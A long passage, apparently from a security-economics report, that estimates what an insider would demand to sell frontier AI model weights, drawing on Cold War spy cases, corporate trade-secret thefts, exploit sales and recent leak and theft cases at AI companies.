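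Charney, a psychiatrist, interviewed three convicted spies: Hanssen, fellow FBI agent Earl Pitts, and Brian Regan, a former Air Force sergeant who had tried to sell satellite secrets. All three had wanted money, but Charney traces their decision to spy to "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person." He divides a spy's life into ten stages, from early experiences that leave the person vulnerable, through a crisis and the start of spying, to regret and prison. He thinks the right incentives could persuade a spy to confess at some of these stages.

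Charney's account would explain why spies with salaries and pensions risked everything for fairly modest sums. But he based it on three men who spoke to him after their arrest, when he was a member of their defense teams. They may have been franker with him than with a prosecutor, but they also had reason to want his sympathy. Many people also feel like failures and remain loyal. The theory is hard to test too, because almost any setback can count as a failure if the person privately defines it as one.

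Hanssen's letters support the idea that some sellers want more than money, and that keeping them as spies also requires attention. In March 2000, after the Russians failed to reply to him, he complained that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and wrote, "I hate silence."

### Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes

Ames is the clearest case of a seller in financial trouble. He was going through a divorce in 1985, and he based his first asking price of $50,000 on his debts, not on the value of the names he could sell. A colleague with the same access but no debts might have asked for far more or refused to sell.

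Debt does not explain why Ames kept spying for nearly nine years. In an interview after his arrest, he said he had wanted the money "because of what it said about me", namely that he was not a failure. This may be partly self-justification, but it fits his conduct better than the debts do, because a wish to feel successful has no obvious limit, unlike a debt that can be paid off.

Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba and took almost no money for it. At her sentencing in 2002, she called American policy toward Cuba cruel and unfair. "I felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself," she said. A speech to a judge is weak evidence of motive, but the fact that she took so little money supports hers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use her as their example of someone recruited for her views, and Hanssen as their example of someone motivated by money.

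Montes evaded detection for 17 years, according to the title of a book by former FBI agent Peter Lapp, reviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Book Review*. The FBI arrested her ten days after September 11, 2001, and she received a 25-year sentence. She was released in January 2023, according to Global Liberty Alliance's *How the FBI Helped Nab the Notorious Spy*, an interview with Lapp. She spent more than 21 years in custody, although Cuba had paid her almost nothing. In the formula, her B must have been negative by more than her expected loss, so Cuba did not need to pay her to offset that loss.

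The buyer does not have to share the insider's cause. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was passing it to China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list employees who serve a cause among those an attacker might persuade to cooperate, and an attacker could pretend to represent that cause. An AI company's employee might therefore be tricked into helping a government they would never knowingly help, and do it for little or no money.

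### When the payment is not a price

For 73 of Herbig's 209 people, about a third, the coders found no money motive. Any payment these people received was probably a courtesy from the buyer or a contribution to expenses, and a larger or smaller sum would have made little difference. The same goes for the atomic spies who took no pay. Payments in these cases don't measure what the secrets cost.

Cuba still had costs, however, because it had to find Montes, win her cooperation, communicate with her secretly and protect her for years.

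A buyer also cannot count on finding such a person among the employees with access to a particular file. If 200 people could reach a model's weights, and they betrayed their employer at Taylor and Snow's maximum rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.2 percent. The true chance could be much higher, because that rate excludes undetected spies and is weak evidence about people whom a foreign service has approached. It would be higher still if some employees strongly believed that the model should belong to the public or to another country.

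An attacker who cannot find a sympathizer needs someone who wants money, so the relevant payments are those to people who spied for money. Herbig's payment figures combine these people with others who accepted cash but had other reasons to spy. If the second group tended to settle for less, the median payment of $10,000 to $99,999 understates what even people willing to sell secrets typically received.

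## How much have buyers paid employees for company secrets?

Most of the spies in Herbig's data earned government salaries. AI engineers have more in common with employees who sold their companies' secrets, since both can take their skills to a competitor and the buyer often wants to profit from what they bring. Courts, companies and police have put figures on the harm in many of these cases, so we can compare it with what the insider received.

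The table covers the main cases outside AI companies. "Promised" means that the insider may never have collected the full sum.

| Employer | What the buyer wanted | Buyer | Insider's reward | Claimed loss or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | Wind-turbine software | Sinovel, a Chinese customer | $1.7 million job contract (promised) | Over $550 million |
| DuPont | Process for making a white pigment | A middleman working for China's Pangang Group | Thousands of dollars for retired engineers | Disputed |
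| Samsung | Memory-chip process | CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker | About $2 million over six years, including salary | Over $1 billion in development costs |
| L3Harris Trenchant | Eight hacking tools | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | About $1.3 million, of over $4 million promised | $35 million (the court awarded $10 million) |
| LGT | Data on bank clients | German intelligence | €4 million to €5 million | No total for the bank; clients paid €626 million in back taxes |
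| Twitter | Data on critics of the Saudi government | A Saudi official | Watch and cash worth $242,000 | No financial figure |
| Coinbase | Customer data | Criminals | $200 per photographed record (alleged) | $180 million to $400 million |
| C&M Software | An employee's login | Criminals | About $2,700 | About $100 million from one client |
| Tesla | Help with planting malicious software | Criminals | $1 million (offered, refused) | None |

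### Rewards in the form of a job

AMSC, a Massachusetts company formerly called American Superconductor, sold software and components for wind turbines. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, was its biggest customer. According to the US Department of Justice, Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC, but stole the technology instead of paying.

The thief was Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. Fox Business' *Federal judge fines Chinese wind turbine maker $1.5 million* reports from court documents that Sinovel offered him a contract for $1.7 million over six years, and that he had downloaded the code within days. The contract essentially doubled his salary, according to the indictment cited in GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018).

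The contract was worth about $283,000 a year, so Karabasevic had presumably been earning about $140,000. Sinovel was offering him about $850,000 more over six years than he would have made at AMSC. That may overstate the price of the code, because Sinovel would also have had an experienced engineer working for it.

A job is a cheap way to pay an insider. It replaces the salary the insider stands to lose, which is part of L in the earlier formula, and if the buyer needs the insider's skills anyway, much of the payment is no extra cost. A job also gives the insider a respectable explanation for the money, but it leaves the insider dependent on a buyer who can stop paying at any time. Karabasevic had little chance to collect. Power Magazine reports that an Austrian court sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to pay AMSC $270,000. His lawyer said he had been "unhappy" in his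 job, so money may not have been his only motive.

The rewards in a recent South Korean case also came through employment. Prosecutors accused a former Samsung researcher of helping CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker, obtain one of Samsung's production processes. They said CXMT paid him about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years, including a signing bonus and stock options. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the process.

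Sometimes an insider's only reward is success in a new job. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, with obtaining secrets of its 2-nanometer process from former colleagues. He had moved to Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-production equipment. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer improve its equipment and win more orders from TSMC.

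In the DuPont case, most of the money went to a middleman. Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold China's state-controlled Pangang Group a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. He had gotten the process from former DuPont employees. The FBI said that he and his wife paid retired engineers thousands of dollars for sensitive documents, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Calif. man convicted of economic espionage for selling DuPont secrets*. In 2009 Pangang gave the couple's company a $17 million contract to build a factory.

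The US Department of Justice said Liew and his associates had sold the secrets for more than $20 million. The judge ordered him to forfeit $28 million, which Fortune (2014) describes as everything he and his company had received from Pangang. Some of that money presumably paid for legitimate engineering work. If only a tenth of it was for the secrets, Liew and his company would still have received $2.8 million for documents that had cost him thousands of dollars.

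The retired engineers had no salary to lose, and some may not have thought of themselves as thieves, since according to Liew's lawyer they never raised any objections. Both would have lowered the minimum payment they would accept. Liew, who knew what Pangang wanted and could deal with it directly, kept the difference between what Pangang paid him and what he paid them. An insider who sells through a broker can therefore receive a small part of what the final buyer spends.

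### Why claimed losses run high

At least five figures are in circulation for what AMSC lost:

- An AMSC spokesperson put the damage from Sinovel's breaches of contract at up to $250 million, according to Power Magazine.
- The judge found that AMSC's losses from the theft exceeded $550 million.
- The indictment alleged a loss of more than $800 million, according to the US Department of Justice.
- Prosecutors later cited a loss of more than $1 billion in shareholder equity.
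- AMSC sought more than $1.2 billion in Chinese courts, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*.

In the end, Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of what the judge found.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The $800 million matches the value of the orders that Sinovel did not honor. That is revenue, and AMSC would have spent part of it on making and delivering the goods. The fall in the share price reflects the loss of AMSC's biggest customer, and the shares would also have fallen if Sinovel had broken its contracts without stealing anything. The theft's share of the damage is hard to estimate because having the software made it easier for Sinovel to do without AMSC.

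US sentencing rules also encourage high estimates. Under the federal guidelines, a larger loss means a longer recommended sentence, and judges can use the loss the thief intended if it exceeds the actual loss. For trade secrets, they can consider what the information cost to develop, although the owner still has it after the theft. The top band in the guidelines starts at $550 million, so the judge in the Sinovel case may have had no reason to calculate how far the losses exceeded that figure.

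Prosecutors want a figure that reflects the seriousness of the crime, the victim wants compensation, and the defense wants a low figure. Liew's lawyer told the court that the stolen secrets were not very valuable to DuPont (Taipei Times, 2014). That could be true even if Pangang found them very valuable, since DuPont could still make pigment as before and would lose money only if the new factory took its customers or pushed down prices.

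Restitution usually reflects provable financial harm better than the loss claimed in an indictment does, but a settlement can also depend on how much the defendant can pay. None of these amounts measures what the buyer gained. An AI developer whose weights were stolen could claim the cost of training as its loss, even though it would still have the model.

### Hacking tools with a published price

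Exploits are code that uses a flaw in software to break into a device. Of the goods in the table, they are the most like model weights, because they are digital, cost almost nothing to copy and are useful to the buyer without much further development. They also lose value, because they stop working once the software's maker fixes the flaw. Unlike weights, they have an established market, where some brokers publish what they will pay.

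Peter Williams, an Australian, sold eight exploit components belonging to his employer, Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. In April 2022 he used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rate on the open market, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

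Each tool had its own written contract. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives several of the prices from court documents. The first tool sold for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract priced another at $2 million, in line with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell the last tool for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and the rest in two installments. One contract also offered him $10,000 a month for technical support.

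The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, but he collected only about $1.3 million. The broker generally made a first payment after confirming that the code worked, and further payments only if it kept working. Like the KGB's installments to Ames and Hanssen, this arrangement protected the buyer from paying for something useless. It also meant that the broker still owed Williams money when he confessed in August 2025.

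Prosecutors said Williams had earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024. The broker paid him a little over half as much as Trenchant did over those years. Williams told the court he had been suffering from depression, burnout and financial difficulties, while prosecutors blamed a growing taste for luxury.

Williams was sentenced to seven years and three months in prison. At his 2024 salary, he would lose about $5.6 million in pay over that time, more than all the contracts promised, without counting the value of his freedom. The sales made financial sense only if he thought he had a good chance of getting away with them. He had some reason to think so. When Trenchant learned of a leak in October 2024, it put him in charge of the internal investigation, after which it fired one of his subordinates. He made his last sale while the FBI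 was running its own investigation.

The loss claimed in Williams's case is much less well supported than the payments. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he admitted costing his employer $35 million. That figure appears to come from his own estimate, in an FBI interview, of the value of just two of the eight tools. His lawyer complained that the government had supplied a summary of the company's losses only a day before sentencing. The court ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*.

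Williams's pay as a share of the harm to Trenchant depends heavily on which figures are used. The $1.3 million he received is about 4 percent of the claimed loss but 13 percent of the restitution. The $4 million in the contracts is 40 percent of the restitution. These percentages use the harm to Trenchant because nobody has published what Operation Zero earned by reselling the tools. It did resell some of them, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

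### Bank data bought by tax authorities

Heinrich Kieber, a former data-entry clerk at the Liechtenstein bank LGT, copied client data and offered it to German intelligence. Accountancy Age's *Interpol hunts Liechtenstein mole* puts the price at €4 million to €5 million ($6 million to $7.5 million at the time). A statement of facts from a later European Court of Human Rights case, reproduced by Lexploria, gives about €4 million and says German government spokespersons confirmed the purchase in February 2008. The court's judgment, on BAILII, dates the sale to 2006 and says the data concerned 800 people, which works out to €5,000 per person at a price of €4 million.

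Germany paid Kieber less than 1 percent of what it recovered in back taxes. *Taxman rakes in hundreds of millions thanks to stolen bank data* (Dissent, 2010) reports that voluntary disclosures during the investigation had brought in about €626 million by April 2010. The theft also cost the bank's side more than Kieber made from it. *Liechtenstein bank owes tax dodger damages, court rules* (2010) reports that a court in Vaduz awarded a single client €7.3 million because LGT's former subsidiary had not warned the client that his data had been stolen.

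German authorities kept buying data. The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, has published figures for 11 data sets that the state bought from 2010 on. They cost about €19.4 million in total, an average of nearly €1.8 million each. The buyer was a wealthy government that repeatedly bought the same kind of data and could measure its returns in tax revenue.

The return on these purchases depends on which revenue is counted. Land NRW's *Faktenblatt zur PK „Internationale Aktivitäten der NRW-Steuerfahndung“* (2016) reports €240 million in additional taxes from analyzing the data, against a cost by then of €17.9 million, or about €13 for every euro spent. Norbert Walter-Borjans, the state's former finance minister, told Kontrast, an Austrian news site, that the total was €7.2 billion, or nearly €380 per euro. About 80 percent of that money came from people who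 were not in the data but turned themselves in because they feared they might be. Estimates of the value to the buyer can therefore vary almost thirtyfold with the method of counting, even when the buyer is a government that publishes its accounts.

### Bribes for access, and a million-dollar refusal

Some buyers pay employees for access rather than secrets. In July 2025, police arrested João Nazareno Roque, an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects Brazilian banks to the country's payment systems. Police said he had sold his login for 5,000 reais and received another 10,000 for further help, about $2,700 in total. The thieves took more than 540 million reais, roughly $100 million, from a single client of the company.

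Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data. In a lawsuit over the breach, customers allege that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. The criminals used the data to trick customers into handing over their money, and also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and expected the breach to cost between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers.

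The Saudi government bought user information from inside Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, looked up personal information on critics of the Saudi royal family for a Saudi official. After his conviction in 2022, the trial court ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the luxury watch and cash transfers he had received. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of accessing data on thousands of accounts. He left for Saudi Arabia before they could charge him.

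This kind of access may not be enough to steal model weights, since an ordinary support agent or a single login may not reach them. The low payments in Brazil and at Coinbase better indicate the cost of bribing someone in a peripheral role. If a company gives such people a route to the weights, an attacker could avoid its engineers, who are more expensive to bribe.

The highest of these offers failed. In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. His group planned to steal data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid. The employee told Tesla, which informed the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov that August. He later pleaded guilty.

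The employee turned down about 370 times what Roque is said to have accepted. The refusal does not show whether $2 million would also have failed, or whether the employee expected Kriuchkov to pay. The employee may have thought the risk too great or found the idea unacceptable at any price. But the case shows that it is risky to treat the payments in the table as a going rate. Kriuchkov's offer also hurt his group far more than a failed approach is supposed to, because the group lost the operation and one of its members.

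### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

These cases show what the insider received and sometimes what the victim lost, but few show what a buyer gained from a whole program of theft. The best-documented program is East Germany's. Its foreign intelligence service ran informants in West German companies and research institutes throughout the Cold War and kept detailed records. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those records to estimate how the espionage affected East German industry.

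According to an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), the service logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Most of the informants were ordinary salaried employees such as engineers. Each entry includes a date, a source and keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign the material to 16 industries. They then measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital, in East and West Germany.

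Their basic comparison asks whether an industry that received more stolen information subsequently caught up with its West German counterpart. In simplified form:

change in productivity gap = β × (items received ÷ industry output) + other factors

The other factors include each country's patenting, the initial size of the gap, and lasting differences between industries. In the 2017 version, β was about −0.049 over three years, with output in millions of euros. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives the standard deviation of the information flow (a measure of its typical variation) as 1.4 items per million euros. Multiplying the two gives a narrowing of about 6.9 percentage points. In the published version, the figure is 7.3 points, according to ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy think tank.

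This correlation could be misleading if East Germany spied hardest in industries where it already expected to fall behind or catch up. Glitz and Meyersson therefore tried two other approaches. One used only the flow of information they would have expected from informants already active in 1970. The other used the sudden drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. Both produced somewhat larger effects. The economists also found no clear sign that 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen information, gained on West Germany in the same industries.

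In the published estimate, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War without the espionage. If East German industry was 35 percent as productive as West German industry, as the earlier version's data imply, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without the espionage. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. One 2017 version put the reduction at about 6 percent, and another put it at 10.3 percent, according to ITIF (2020).

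By the lower estimate, espionage added about €4.6 billion to East German industrial output in 1988, or 7.3 billion West German marks at the time. The former head of the intelligence service put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. At the unofficial exchange rate, that totals about 17.5 million West German marks, which suggests a return of about 400 to 1 on known spending. ITIF reports a return of over 500 to 1 from another version of the study.

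Those ratios are too high. The gain in 1988 came from nearly two decades of espionage, while the cost covers one year. The operating budget probably also leaves out the salaries of the roughly 260 full-time staff in the science and technology section, and it excludes what factories spent to use the information. Dividing the 1988 gain alone by 20 years of such budgets would cut the return to about 20 to 1. The service itself estimated its annual benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks by the end of the 1980s, and dividing that by one year's budget gives a similar result. Even 20 to 1 would be an excellent return, though Glitz and Meyersson warn that the cost figures are unreliable.

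The budget also puts a rough upper limit on the average price the service paid per item. In 1988 the service received 15,658 pieces of scientific and technical information. If it had spent its entire operating budget on them, including the money for political and military espionage, each would have cost about 1,100 West German marks. Evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and those items account for most of the gain in productivity. The typical informant delivered four items.

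A thief after model weights already knows which file is valuable, so would not need to collect thousands of documents to find it. But the East German results also suggest that stolen technology helps most when the buyer could almost develop it alone, since the gains were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. East German companies in industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which suggests that espionage discouraged them from doing their own research.

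### Does pay follow the wage or the secret?

Where buyers offered a job, they seem to have based the reward on the insider's salary. Sinovel offered Karabasevic about twice his old pay. An offer of 1 percent of the $800 million in orders it wanted to avoid would have been $8 million, nearly five times as much. The sums paid to Roque and the DuPont retirees were also tiny compared with what the buyers hoped to gain. These buyers paid close to the minimum, perhaps because the insiders had nobody else to sell to or did not know what their help was worth.

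Kieber's wages cannot explain the €4 million he received. If he had earned €60,000 a year at the bank, it would have been 67 years' pay. Like Shcherbakov, who sold the FBI the file on Hanssen, he had one thing to sell and needed enough money to disappear afterwards. He could also see that the data were worth far more than €4 million to a tax authority. Newspapers reported what he was paid, so later sellers of bank data could find out.

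Williams could judge the value of his goods even better, because the broker advertised its prices. Sellers in these two markets did much better than Roque, but buyers of bank data still kept most of the value. North Rhine-Westphalia paid sellers no more than about 7 percent of the taxes it could trace directly to their data. Competition among buyers probably matters more to the seller than the value of the goods, because a broker that offers too little for an exploit may lose it to a rival.

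Model weights have no published price that an employee could use in bargaining. Without a rival bid, the buyer has little reason to pay more than the least the employee would accept, though that amount would still be high for someone with a large salary and a lot to lose.

For a highly paid insider, a price based on wages can be close to one based on the market. Karabasevic's terms, six years at double pay, would give someone earning Williams's $775,000 a year a total of $9.3 million, about $4.7 million more than their old salary over the same period. Williams's contracts promised him slightly over $4 million, although the broker may not have known his identity or salary.

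## What do the cases at AI companies show so far?

Very few cases have come from AI companies, and none includes a known sale of weights, although such cases should be the best guide to what an employee would demand for model weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The cases that became public in 2026 do not change that. Two developers have had weights leak, and the other four cases concern documents, internal files or conversations.

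| Company | What left, or allegedly left | Known reward | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | None | No known charges |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | None | No known charges |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centers | Job offer at about $14,800 a month, plus bonus and stock | Guilty of trade-secret theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing |
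| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files (alleged) | None, though the engineer had accepted a job at OpenAI | Civil suit |
| Google and other technology companies, charged in 2026 | Hundreds of files, some on processor security (alleged) | None | Criminal charges |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Conversations and photographed files (alleged) | None | Not-guilty plea, trial set for January 2027 |

### Two leaks without a buyer

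Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. There is no sign that anybody paid the leaker.

A buyer would have had little reason to pay, because researchers could get the weights free by filling in a form. So many people had copies that the leaker ran little risk. Someone who thought the model should be public might also have enjoyed leaking it. In the earlier formula, c and L were small and B may have been negative.

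LLaMA was also much smaller and cheaper to train than frontier models. Meta reported using about a million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train the largest version. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is about $2 million, compared with RAND's figure of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month as the leak. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit easily on a cheap portable drive. In July 2023 Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2.

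The second leak came from a customer. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy stored each weight with reduced precision, which makes the file smaller but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Mensch called the model old. Mistral had built it by further training Llama 2, whose weights were already public. Because the leaker worked for a customer, Mistral could not have prevented the leak by vetting its own staff or paying them more.

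These are presumably the one or two leaks that RAND counted in 2024. They differ from the theft of a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers only remote access. Few people can copy such weights, so investigators can narrow down the suspects, and the thief faces prison. We therefore can't infer what someone able to copy them would want in return from two people who gave weights away for nothing.

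The lack of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and a government using a stolen model in secret has no reason to announce it. If there had been three thefts, each with a 50 percent chance of becoming public by now, the chance that all three would still be secret would be 0.5³, or about 13 percent. If each had only a 10 percent chance, it would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The record therefore makes frequent, clumsy thefts unlikely, but a few careful ones could have stayed secret.

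### Linwei Ding's job offer

The only case at an AI company with a documented offer of money involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to prosecutors, he took secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train and run its models. The secrets included details of its custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a specialized network card. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

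VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 stolen pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, he first copied the contents of Google's files into notes on his work laptop, which helped him avoid detection. Copying into notes works for text but not for terabytes of model weights.

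In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of the Chinese start-up Rongshu emailed Ding to offer him the job of chief technology officer. According to the indictment, the offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus an annual bonus and company stock. The salary alone came to about $178,000 a year, probably less than many experienced Google engineers earned in salary and shares. The stock could have been worth much more if the start-up had succeeded.

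The salary Rongshu offered is a poor measure of what Ding's documents cost. He had started copying before the emails arrived, so the offer cannot explain the first uploads unless he and Rongshu had already talked. The salary would also have paid for an engineer with experience of Google's systems, just as Sinovel would have been paying for Karabasevic's own experience. And the indictment describes the terms of an offer, which doesn't establish that Ding received the money.

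By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and become its chief executive. VOA reports that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. An insider who starts a company needs investors rather than a buyer for the secrets, and what he earns depends on how well the company does. Building a company on stolen weights would be harder, because a start-up that suddenly offered a frontier model would have to explain where it came from.

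Google nearly missed the theft. In December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. According to VOA, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before resigning. Google suspended his access and searched his earlier network activity only when it later learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The search uncovered the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be at work when he was in China.

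The FBI arrested Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of that verdict on August 20, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions, which carry up to ten years in prison per count. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

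The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding copied documents for almost a year, and Google didn't find out until about 19 months after the first upload. Taking know-how from one of the world's richest technology companies evidently did not require a large budget or an intelligence service.

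Some costs came much later, when the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan in October 2026, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. VOA reports that the measures bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their debt. For an investment firm that wants American partners, that could cost more than Ding's salary would have. But nobody could have budgeted for the sanctions in 2022, so they probably didn't affect the decision to back him.

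### Files from xAI and secrets sent to Iran

The next case also involves a change of employer, but the link between the files and the new job is only alleged. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. xAI alleged that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and then copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning. xAI says that it discovered the copying by reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files when its lawyers questioned him. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

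xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. The job offer therefore can't be treated as payment for files. AI companies compete hard for experienced engineers, and Li could have received the same offer without taking anything.

Li earned the $7 million as an employee, but it still matters to the price. Unvested shares count toward L in the formula, so if an engineer has $7 million in unvested shares and sees a 5 percent chance of getting caught, those shares add $350,000 to the minimum acceptable payment. Once the engineer has sold vested shares, that money no longer depends on keeping the job, although a court could still award damages. An employee may therefore accept the lowest payment just after selling shares, and is often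 about to leave then anyway.

In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. According to the indictment, the three moved hundreds of files to personal devices and other unauthorized places, including Iran. The files allegedly included secrets about the security of mobile processors, so they were less closely related to model weights than Ding's documents were.

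Google's security staff noticed Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023 and cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say that in December, the night before she and her husband traveled to Iran, she took about two dozen photos of his work screen, which showed another company's secrets. If so, Google's monitoring blocked one route but could not prevent her from using a relative's access to a different employer's files.

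The charges describe no buyer or payment. Some of the files allegedly went to Iran, but that does not establish that its government asked for them. Until prosecutors prove more, the case is evidence about how secrets may leave companies, but not about what they cost.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent case, the alleged target was mainly executives' conversations. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan,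 a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes the evidence in the complaint. Cameras had filmed Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder along with his wallet and identification.

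The complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings, and it mentions no buyer or payment. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential material, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. That need not contradict OpenAI's statement, since the material could have been something other than weights, code or customer data.

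The closest thing to a reward in this case is again a job. In an October 18 court filing, prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). If that is right, his unvested stock kept him from taking the job, so he remained inside the company. Recruiting an engineer is legal, and the prosecutors did not say the recordings were part of any deal.

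The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Prosecutors cited his one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12 as a reason to keep the case sealed until his arrest, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). His lawyers said he had bought them more than two weeks before the recorders were allegedly installed, so that the family could spend his paternity leave there. They added that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the day after the arrest.

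Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He faces no espionage charge. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case, set the trial for January 20, 2027. The judge was worried that the defense was not getting all the evidence it should.

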